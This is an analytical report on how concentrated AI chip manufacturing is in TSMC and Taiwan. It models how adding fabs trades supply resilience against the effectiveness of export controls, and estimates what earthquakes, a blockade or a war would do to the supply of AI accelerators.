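# Supply-chain resilience and the governability of concentrated chip manufacturing

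## How AI chips are made and where production is concentrated

Nearly all of the processors behind the most capable AI systems come from one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, an earthquake-prone island that China claims as its territory. Governments in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Europe and India are paying companies to build chip factories elsewhere, so that no single disaster or war can stop supply. This aim is usually called resilience, which means that chip supply can continue, or recover quickly, when the world loses access to a site or a country.

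Some of these governments, especially the US government, also want to see where AI chips go and restrict who gets them. Their ability to do so (governability) has so far depended on only a few companies in a few countries making the chips. Adding a new producing country makes the supply chain more resilient, but restricting AI chips may then require that country's government to cooperate too.

### From a design in California to a data centre

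An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia sells most of them. Nvidia designs processors, such as the Blackwell GPU of 2024, but it owns no factories, and other companies do nearly all of the physical work. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) lists these suppliers, and most of the supply chain is in Asia.

The first step is fabrication, which Nvidia outsources to foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. It uses two, TSMC and Samsung, but its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators both rely on TSMC processes, according to the research organization Epoch AI. In factories called fabs, TSMC builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, each of which yields many chips. It prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine is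 about the size of a bus and costs more than $200 million. ASML builds around forty a year for three serious customers, according to *The Geography of Compute*, a 2026 essay on the industry's history.

Process generations are named in nanometres, though the names are now heavily influenced by marketing. The OECD's *The chip landscape* explains that a fab needs EUV machines for the 5-nanometre generation and every later one. In 2026, the leading edge, meaning the most advanced processes in volume production, is 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips. These brought in 33% and 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue respectively in the third quarter (黃, 2026, *台積電財報*). Blackwell belongs to the earlier 5-nanometre generation, so an accelerator can matter a great deal for AI without being at the leading edge, though making it still requires ASML's EUV machines.

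AI processors need very fast memory beside them. Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at 13–14%.

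Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one accelerator. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that gives them short, dense connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing, and cloud companies and AI developers install the finished systems by the thousand in data centres.

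Some production steps limit output more than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers just named used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. In principle, then, accelerators could have taken wafers from phones and laptops, but there were almost no other customers to take packaging from. In June 2026, however, TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) described a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity as well.

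This division of labour is about forty years old. In 1979 Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published design rules that let engineers lay out a chip without knowing the details of the factory, and a design gradually became a file that its owner could send to any suitable fab. Taiwan's government put about $100 million into TSMC in 1987, and Morris Chang founded the company to manufacture chips for everyone and design none of its own. *The Geography of Compute* contrasts TSMC with Intel, which kept design and manufacture together, was slow to invest in EUV machines, and lost its lead in the 2010s. Catching up with TSMC is expensive because the company has spent nearly $240 billion on capacity in ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

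### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM makes a convenient worked example, with three suppliers whose shares are roughly 57%, 22% and 21%:

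57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) reports this value for HBM. He gives only the leader's share, and the other two shares are a split that fits his total. His August 2026 paper measures the whole AI supply chain on this one scale.

| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI models, by usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
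| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The packaging figure is 90², or 8,100. Akimitsu does not square the remaining 10% because his sources do not always break such remainders down by firm, so the true value could be slightly higher (8,200 if a single rival held all of it). He draws the market around CoWoS, TSMC's own technology, because he thinks the boundary belongs where substitution becomes hard. One could object that this choice was bound to put TSMC on top, but it seems to be the right boundary for current accelerators.

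When the index is high, the main risk to buyers may be losing supply rather than paying higher prices. Based on Epoch AI's figures, packaging made up about 15% of component spending at the end of 2025. If TSMC doubled its packaging prices, an accelerator's components would cost roughly 15% more, but if it stopped packaging, almost no accelerators would be available. Akimitsu argues more generally that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, the danger is losing the input. A chokepoint is a step like this, with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others.

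For leading-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), Akimitsu gives a share rather than an index. He puts 92% in Taiwan, a figure he credits to work from 2021. Newer figures are similar. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says Taiwan physically makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and The Hilltop (2026) quotes the US International Trade Administration for "over 90 percent". Data on manufacturing capacity support these suspiciously round figures. TSMC holds the vast majority of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and its 3-nanometre lines outside Taiwan start up only in 2027 and 2028. It is still safer to say "nearly all" than "all", because Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights.

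Wider definitions give much lower shares. For all logic chips below 20 nanometres, the OECD counts monthly capacity of 1.55 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, so Taiwan has less than twice the American capacity. On 4 December 2026, Donald Trump said that TSMC makes nearly 100% of the world's chips. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) compares this claim with Counterpoint Research's figure for TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue, which was 75% in the third quarter. That market excludes companies such as Micron that make their own chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, puts TSMC at 44% of a broader market that includes many of them. The narrow definition is the relevant one for AI controls because a 14-nanometre fab cannot make a Blackwell chip.

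### One place, one company, one government

Some of these percentages are for Taiwan and others are for TSMC, and they are close enough to be confused. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at over 78%, while Counterpoint's 75% is for TSMC. The US Commerce Department's April 2024 estimate of more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips is also for TSMC, including its fabs outside Taiwan. These three figures measure different kinds of concentration, which can change independently.

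Geographic concentration makes chip production vulnerable to an earthquake or a blockade. That concentration falls when production starts somewhere else, whoever owns the new fab. TSMC has finished building a second fab in Arizona and now plans to start 3-nanometre production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. The research firm TrendForce expects the United States to hold about 28% of advanced capacity by 2030, SemiMedia reports. But TSMC also told investors that over the next few years it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six plants abroad.

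When production is concentrated in one company, that company runs the fabs, decides which customers to accept, and checks who they are. The Arizona fab does not change this. If TSMC moved half of its packaging lines to Arizona, Akimitsu's index for packaging would still be 8,100, because the index measures concentration by firm, regardless of location. It would fall only if Samsung, Intel or a new foundry received orders.

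Chip production is also concentrated under the legal reach of one government, often the United States, even for chips that never enter the country. Nvidia is a US company, so its accelerators need US licences for many destinations, even when TSMC made the processor in Taiwan. Since October 2023, the requirement has also covered buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A separate US regulation, the foreign direct product rule, extends controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology. New fabs in allied countries need not weaken this legal reach if they make chips for American designers or use American tools, but a Chinese foundry that could do without both would weaken it considerably.

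Other governments also have power over chip production. Taiwan's government had to approve TSMC's plan for 3-nanometre production in Kumamoto, Japan, as Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026. When TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States that July, Taiwan's cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The government of the country where a fab is located has authority over it, whatever other governments can also demand of its owner.

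### Why governments look to chips

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad. Officials define the goods by technical measures, which for AI chips include processing performance and the speed of connections and memory. To ship a listed item to a listed destination, a company applies for a licence, which the government can grant, refuse or grant with conditions.

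In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, its accelerator for the Chinese market, to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In August the government granted licences for some customers, which brought Nvidia about $60 million in sales. In February 2026 it licensed small shipments of a stronger chip, the H200, on condition that the chips be inspected in the United States, which exposes them to a 25% import tariff. Nvidia reported that month that it had earned nothing under the H200 licence and did not know whether the Chinese government would allow the imports.

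*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the standard account of why chips suit this kind of control. It begins with why computing power matters. Developers had been doubling the amount used to train notable models roughly every six months, and using more had reliably made models more capable. The paper then names four properties that make computing power feasible to govern.

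- Detectability: large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, large at the time, would have used more than 25 megawatts.
- Excludability: to use a chip, someone must possess it or rent it from whoever does, and the holder can say no.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their performance in fairly objective units.
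- Supply-chain concentration: a small number of companies dominate design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, once they are public. The four properties remain a useful framework, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still builds its discussion of computing power on them. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and that training spread over many sites would be harder to detect. They also report the worry that export controls push China to build its own supply chain faster, and so exhaust the leverage the controls depend on. They note the reply that China was already trying to build one before the controls of October 2022.

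Detectability, excludability and quantifiability depend mostly on the hardware. An accelerator would be just as bulky, countable and power-hungry if twenty companies made it. Supply-chain concentration depends instead on how the industry is organized, so subsidies for new fabs might change it. Much depends on which kind of concentration they change. Fabs that TSMC builds in allied countries reduce the dependence on Taiwan and may leave the US government with most of its control, or they may give each host government a veto that it will one day use. It remains unclear whether concentration at TSMC helps govern AI, which governments it would help, and how much harm it would cause if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

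## Why several suppliers protect supply but complicate control

A small model shows how new fabs can make chip supply safer while weakening chip controls. Its probabilities are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Interchangeable fabs

Suppose that n fabs make the same chip and any of them can stand in for any other. Each fails in a given year with probability q, independently of the rest. Then all of them fail with probability qⁿ, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 2%, a world with one fab has a 2% chance of losing its whole supply in a year. With four fabs, that chance falls to 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, but the chance of losing some supply rises from 2% to 7.8%.

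If each of the four fabs makes a quarter of the chips, the expected share of output lost is still 4 × 2% × ¼ = 2%. Spreading production replaces a rare catastrophe with smaller, more frequent losses, which is worthwhile if the catastrophe is bad enough. The average loss falls only if the new sites are safer or have spare capacity. If each fab could supply a third of world demand, one failure would cause no shortage and the expected loss would fall to about 0.08%, but the world would have paid for a third more capacity than it normally needs. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, describes the same tradeoff in general terms: diversification increases resilience but requires redundancy and reduces efficiency.

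Now suppose governments want to keep chips from a buyer who can turn to any of n countries. The buyer gets nothing only if all n refuse. If each refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all refuse is pⁿ. At p = 90%, this probability is 90% with one country and 66% with four.

| Fabs (or countries) | All fabs fail | At least one fab fails | Every country refuses the buyer |
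|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.000016% | 7.8% | 66% |

The last column counts any leak as a complete failure, which is sometimes too harsh. With either one country or four of equal capacity, an average of 10% of world output is open to the buyer. Going from one country to four cuts the chance that everything is open from 10% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that at least a quarter is open from 10% to 34%. The damage therefore depends on how much the buyer needs. A developer who wants ten thousand accelerators could get them all from one willing country, but a government equipping a national AI industry might find a quarter of world output far too little, especially since other customers want it too.

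Which countries get the fabs also matters. If four countries each refuse with probability 99%, the chance that all four refuse is 96%, but if one of them drops to 60%, that chance falls to 58%. Corrado's *Clash or Consensus* (c. 2022) found that the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union differed in how they assessed the risk from China and in how willing they were to confront it. South Korea relied on the United States for its security, while China accounted for about half of its chip trade. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls the concentration of the chip supply chain a governance asset to preserve. At a minimum, it recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. In the model, this amounts to keeping n small or, failing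 that, p high.

### A step that every chip must pass

So far the fabs have been substitutes for one another, but an accelerator also needs memory and packaging, and a fab cannot substitute for either. Suppose that chips from all four countries must go to a fifth country for packaging, and that this country also refuses the buyer with probability 90%. The buyer now succeeds only if at least one fab country sells and the packaging country cooperates, which happens with probability 34.4% × 10%, or about 3.4%. Denial therefore works about 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single fab country without a separate packaging step.

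The packaging country is a single point of failure for supply. If its plant has a 2% chance of stopping each year, the annual chance of losing all accelerators is back to 2%, and the three extra fabs add almost no protection against total loss.

Chip production can continue as long as each required step has at least one working supplier. Denying chips to a buyer requires every supplier of at least one step to refuse. Suppose there are m steps with n suppliers each, and each supplier independently fails with probability q or, when asked to deny a buyer, refuses to supply with probability p. Some supply then survives with probability (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ, and denial succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. Adding suppliers at each step makes supply more likely to survive and denial less likely to succeed, while adding required steps does the opposite. If four separate countries did the packaging instead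 of one, the probability of successful denial would drop from 97% to 88%.

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, analyse a fuller version in which suppliers need suppliers of their own. A firm needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each supplier can produce with probability r, and its relationship with the firm works with probability x, so the firm can produce with probability (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ. The economists apply this formula repeatedly along a long chain and find a threshold. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the threshold is x ≈ 84%. Just above it, about 79% of firms can produce, and just below it, almost none can. A slight worsening of every relationship at once, as in a credit squeeze or a pandemic, can therefore do much more harm than a fire at one supplier.

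In the model, firms pursuing their own profits can also end up right at this threshold, where a central planner would never put them. That gives governments a reason to pay for backup that companies would not buy. However, the model assumes countless small firms, while chipmaking has a few enormous ones, so the general logic applies better than the numbers do.

AI chips pass through several steps with very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. The concentration index from the previous section helps estimate n at each step. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, as Akimitsu explains. The result is 2.4 firms for high-bandwidth memory and 1.2 for advanced packaging. So building new fabs without new packaging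 plants may improve resilience, and weaken control, less than the number of new fabs suggests.

A second required step adds protection only when a different government controls it. The 97% figure assumes that the packaging country decides separately from the fab countries, but Taiwan has both fabs and packaging. If its government makes one decision for both, then whenever it gives way, the buyer can get both processors and packaging there, and denial works only 90% of the time.

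### Shared risks and imperfect substitutes

The model's least realistic assumption is that the fabs fail independently. Suppose half of each fab's 2% risk comes from an event that would stop all four, such as a regional war or the loss of a shared supplier. The chance of total loss is then about 1%, roughly 60,000 times the figure in the table, and building a fifth or a tenth fab would barely reduce it. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, could cut off all four fabs if they were there. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) finds the same problem among companies. When suppliers' risks are highly correlated and a company cannot see who supplies its suppliers, adding another supplier reduces its risk very little. Companies respond by diversifying less, which makes it more likely that the whole network fails together.

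Government decisions are correlated too, but here correlation can help. If four governments always make the same decision, they all refuse the buyer 90% of the time, instead of the 66% expected if they decide independently. Their decisions can also be negatively correlated, since each refusal makes the business more valuable to whoever is still willing to sell. In the worst case, the four 10% chances of a sale never overlap, and denial works 60% of the time. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, notes that ordinary sanctions work better when no "black knight" steps in to support the target. A group of neighbouring allies might therefore be good for control, because they could share a China policy, but poor for resilience, because they could be caught in the same war.

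Fabs are also imperfect substitutes. A designer usually has to rework and requalify a chip before a different foundry can make it, so in the first months after a failure n may be 1 for that designer, even if the world has four suitable fabs. Barrot and Sauvagnat, cited by Akimitsu, found that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the input was specific and hard to replace. The same difficulty slows a buyer whom one foundry has refused. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that the power of a chokepoint depends on switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and construction times as well as market share.

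Two TSMC fabs running the same process in different countries are closer substitutes than a TSMC fab and a Samsung fab, so they should do more for resilience, provided one event does not stop both. They may also weaken control less than pⁿ implies, because TSMC can refuse a buyer at both. A new host country becomes a fully independent seller only if it can get the fab to serve customers whom TSMC or the US government wants to refuse.

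Restricting EUV lithography machines limits who can build an advanced fab, and so limits n in later years, but it does not directly determine whom an existing fab serves. In November 2021 the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix halted a plan to install EUV machines at its plant in Wuxi, China, because of US concerns. According to Corrado, the plant still made more than 40% of the company's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. To control whom a fab serves once it has its machines, governments need some authority over the fab's owner or over another step that its chips must pass through.

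### Denying access and gathering information

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains what a government gains when n is close to 1. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to build networks around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut others off and watch what passes through. The paper calls these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect, the latter after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

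Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies could use it to gather information and to cut others off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to force companies to cut other states off. So a state needs suitable laws as well as a hub, and when the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states may have to coordinate. Farrell and Newman contrast these networks with the world oil market, which is too diversified to have a single point of control.

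Tracking chip sales may hold up better than blocking them as production spreads to more suppliers. If three of four equal producers report their sales, officials can account for three quarters of the chips, whereas a buyer refused by three producers can still go to the fourth. The partial record is little help, though, if the buyer that officials worry about uses the fourth producer. A packaging plant that handled every accelerator could supply a nearly complete count by itself. *The Closing Window* gives easier tracking as one reason to keep the supply chain narrow.

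The standard objection to relying on this power is that using it drives others to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman largely accept the point. They think the US decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers led China's government to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Drezner gives the example of China, whose power to coerce others weakened in the long run after it withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010. But he also observes that rival networks are very hard to build from scratch, and that technologies needing huge fixed investments are less vulnerable to disruption. Leading-edge chipmaking needs such investments, so its concentration may erode slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless treats this concentration as a temporary opportunity, because China is investing in its own production to end it.

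Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out how quickly an alternative supplier reduces a dominant state's power. If that state controls a share ω of a country's imports of some input and withholds it, the price of the whole imported bundle rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. With σ = 1.78, the value they use for financial services, the price rises about 19-fold when the state controls 90% and about 8-fold when it controls 80%. With σ = 6, their value for other goods and services, the factors are only 1.6 and 1.4. They did not estimate σ for AI chips. It is probably low in the short run, when designers cannot easily change foundries, and in that case the first tenth of supply to escape control would cost the controlling state a great deal of power. But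 the economists have small and medium-sized countries in mind when they say that a supplier with 10% of the market is enough to resist much coercion. China would need far more than that.

They also find that a dominant state can gain by committing to use less coercion, since other countries then have less reason to pay for alternatives. Farrell and Newman expect American power to erode faster if allies turn away than if rivals do, because allies are most likely to control important hubs or be able to build their own. If that applies to chips, the US government has most to lose by using its controls against the countries now acquiring fabs.

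## What an earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan would interrupt

Earthquakes stop TSMC's fabs for hours or days, and the company has a good record of recovering from them. A blockade could keep chips from leaving Taiwan for months, and a war could destroy the factories.

### Earthquakes

A magnitude 7.4 earthquake on 3 April 2024, Taiwan's largest in 25 years, forced TSMC to stop production and evacuate its staff, Mezha.Media reports. More than 70% of its fab equipment was working again within 10 hours, and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce. The power stayed on, the buildings held, and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped an undisclosed number of wafers in production and lost about NT$3 billion ($92 million), around half a percent of the revenue it expected for the quarter.

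The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker than the 2024 one, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost more. TSMC (2025) again found no structural damage and estimated its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion. Up to 20,000 wafers were affected, according to trade press reports such as SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025). If these were all 12-inch wafers, they amounted to about one day of Taiwan's capacity below 20 nanometres, by the OECD's count. The 2025 earthquake probably did more harm because it struck the south-west, near TSMC's fabs in Tainan, while the 2024 one was off the east coast.

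TSMC warned that its first-quarter revenue would fall near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion. Its results showed revenue of $25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of the range. The earthquake loss was about 0.6% of that revenue. For AI developers, then, each earthquake meant at worst a short delay to some accelerators.

Neither case is much of a guide to what would happen if an earthquake wrecked a building or a row of EUV machines, which ASML could replace only slowly. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC describes anchoring tools and adding seismic isolation to new fabs, but also warns that a prolonged stoppage could lose it important customers.

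### A blockade

China could cut Taiwan off without invading. In *Report Launch* (2025), a transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the American admiral Scott Swift distinguishes a blockade, which is an act of war, from a quarantine, which China could present as law enforcement in its own territory. A quarantine might start with coast guard crews boarding merchant ships. Processors are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so some chip exports could continue if China stopped only ships. A full air and sea blockade would stop chip exports on the first day, even if every fab kept running.

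China might also announce a customs authority to inspect all shipments to and from Taiwan, a possibility that Bloomberg Economics (2026) includes in its blockade scenario. Inspectors who controlled departures could choose which customers received chips. Because chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan, China's government would then control a chokepoint that has so far mostly served the United States.

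If the blockade lasted, the fabs would run short of electricity. Taiwan generated 48% of its power from natural gas in 2025, 35% from coal, 13% from renewables and 1% from nuclear energy, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Taiwan imports the gas and coal, and in spring 2026 it held enough gas for 12 days, coal for 40 days and crude oil for 140 days. The oil would help the fabs little, because Taiwan generates hardly any electricity from it.

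Without gas and coal, about 17% of normal generation remains. CSIS researchers reached a similar figure when they modelled a blockade week by week. With no imports, coal ran out in week nine and electricity fell to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). If Taiwan had built up its stocks and prepared its economy beforehand, it would still have had 80% of its electricity in week eight.

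Rationing could keep the fabs going for part of that time. TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could still supply it in full if Taiwan lost half its generation. If generation fell to 20% of its normal level, TSMC would need almost half of what remained. According to Fox News, researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, think a blockade could halve generation within weeks and force leaders to choose between hospitals and chipmakers.

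These estimates assume that nobody breaks the blockade. CSIS ran its wargame 26 times, with different levels of escalation on each side. In one run, China attacked ships at sea while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity dropped to 35% of normal and recovered within 20 weeks, but more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft were lost. In principle, the chip supply would also have recovered, but only after months of fighting.

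Taiwan's fabs also depend on imports other than fuel. In the 2023 chapter *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, notes that companies in the United States, Japan and other democracies provide the fabs with equipment, engineering, software and consumables every day. A fab stops when any essential material runs out, so a large stock of one chemical cannot make up for a small stock of another.

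### The supply shock of 2026

Taiwan had a partial test of this dependence after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran's retaliation damaged gas facilities in Qatar and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar had supplied 34% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas in 2025, enough for about 16% of its electricity, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026). S&P Global found that no Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May.

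As of May, Taiwan had not run short of electricity or oil, and the government had secured enough gas through September, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). The state-owned gas importer had bought cargoes from the United States, Australia and elsewhere, including some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reported that supply was still stable in late July, after the conflict had spread to the Red Sea. But in April the economy ministry expected the importer to pay about $6.5 billion extra for gas and oil by June or July.

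A helium shortage was a more specific threat to the fabs. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and leak detection, and have no large-scale substitute. Taiwan bought about 86% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. This dependence was fairly new. Four years earlier, Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium, was 46%, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Prices nearly doubled in some cases, but TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen no significant impact.

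TSMC had expanded its helium recycling after earlier shortages and can recover up to 80–90% of what it uses. At those rates, a given stock lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling. Smaller chipmakers often lack recycling equipment, and Simorre found that they faced delays and thinner margins. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

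Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed a warning from former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger that an interruption to the island's energy could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry had a reasonable case for the kind of shock Taiwan had just experienced. When it lost supplies from Qatar, Taiwan brought in shipments from elsewhere, which is good evidence that it can replace a supplier. But a blockade would stop those shipments too, so the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence that Taiwan could withstand one.

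### Estimates of what a war would cost

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10.2% of world GDP. Bloomberg Economics updated the estimate in February 2026 to $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in the first year.

Both versions add up losses from missing chips, disrupted trade and financial panic. The economists assume factories cut output in line with the fall in chip supply, and they include knock-on effects, such as weaker demand for metal when carmakers stop production. They represent sanctions as tariffs and financial panic as a jump in a standard index of market volatility. Where an industry faces both a shortage of chips and a loss of exports, the 2026 version counts only the larger shock.

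| Assumption or result (2026 version) | Year-long blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other chip-using industries | −30% | −65% outside China |
| US–China trade | 50% tariffs | stops entirely |
| Volatility shock | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
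| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |

South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP in the war scenario, a far larger share than either of the main combatants would lose. The economists assume that the war and the blockade each last a year so that the two can be compared, although they think a war of a few months is more plausible and expect a blockade to end much sooner. They also assume that nobody uses nuclear weapons or strikes the American or Chinese homeland. If all production that depends on chips stopped, the loss from a war would exceed 15% of world GDP, though stockpiles would reduce it.

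In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a confidential McKinsey report that the New York Times later obtained. The report estimated that losing access to Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. These losses are larger than those Bloomberg Economics estimates for an entire war, so the range of uncertainty is wide. Raymond Greene, the US representative in Taiwan, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026), but his statement is best read as a diplomatic warning.

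The condition of the fabs afterwards may matter more than the first year's figure. If a blockade leaves them intact but idle, Bloomberg Economics expects exports to take months to restart. If a war destroys them, each replacement would take two to three years to build, judging by remarks to investors from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Precision strikes might spare the fabs, but the fabs are close to military targets, and engineers may not want to work under siege.

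### What would happen to AI computing

Bloomberg Economics assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips. The loss would be closer to total for AI accelerators, because they use a narrower range of processes and nearly all of them need TSMC's packaging. Production of new Nvidia and AMD accelerators would stop, as would production of the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. South Korea could keep making high-bandwidth memory during a blockade, but there would be no processors to package most of it with. The main accelerators still in production would be those from Chinese foundries and any that Samsung or Intel could make and package themselves.

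Estimates of chip stocks differ. McKinsey found in 2022 that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, while Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run down within weeks. Stocks of accelerators are probably at the low end of this range, since cloud companies have been installing accelerators as fast as they can get them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta told investors in late 2025 that demand for computing exceeded supply. Systems already being assembled outside Taiwan would provide a few more weeks of deliveries.

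Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, because they need power and maintenance but nothing more from TSMC. As a rough estimate, if the world's AI computing power doubles every year and 5% of chips fail annually, a year without new accelerators would leave 95% of the original computing power running, but less than half of what had been expected by then. A three-month stop would leave computing power about 16% below the expected level, before counting failures. Companies could keep offering their existing models, but they would have to take chips from other uses for larger training runs.

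A stoppage would also roughly freeze the distribution of computing power. There would be few new accelerators for export controls to restrict, so governments would have to control chips already sold and remote access through cloud companies instead. Countries with many data centres would keep their lead for a while. China would be the most likely to narrow the gap, if its own foundries kept working.

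### Why a fab abroad may not be enough

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited TSMC's Arizona fab to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States. Mickle reports that the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In a blockade, chips like this one would pile up in Arizona, and the fab would add nothing to the supply of accelerators until a plant elsewhere could package them. Packaging in Taiwan is the single required step from the reliability model above, and TSMC's plans for packaging in Arizona are meant to remove it.

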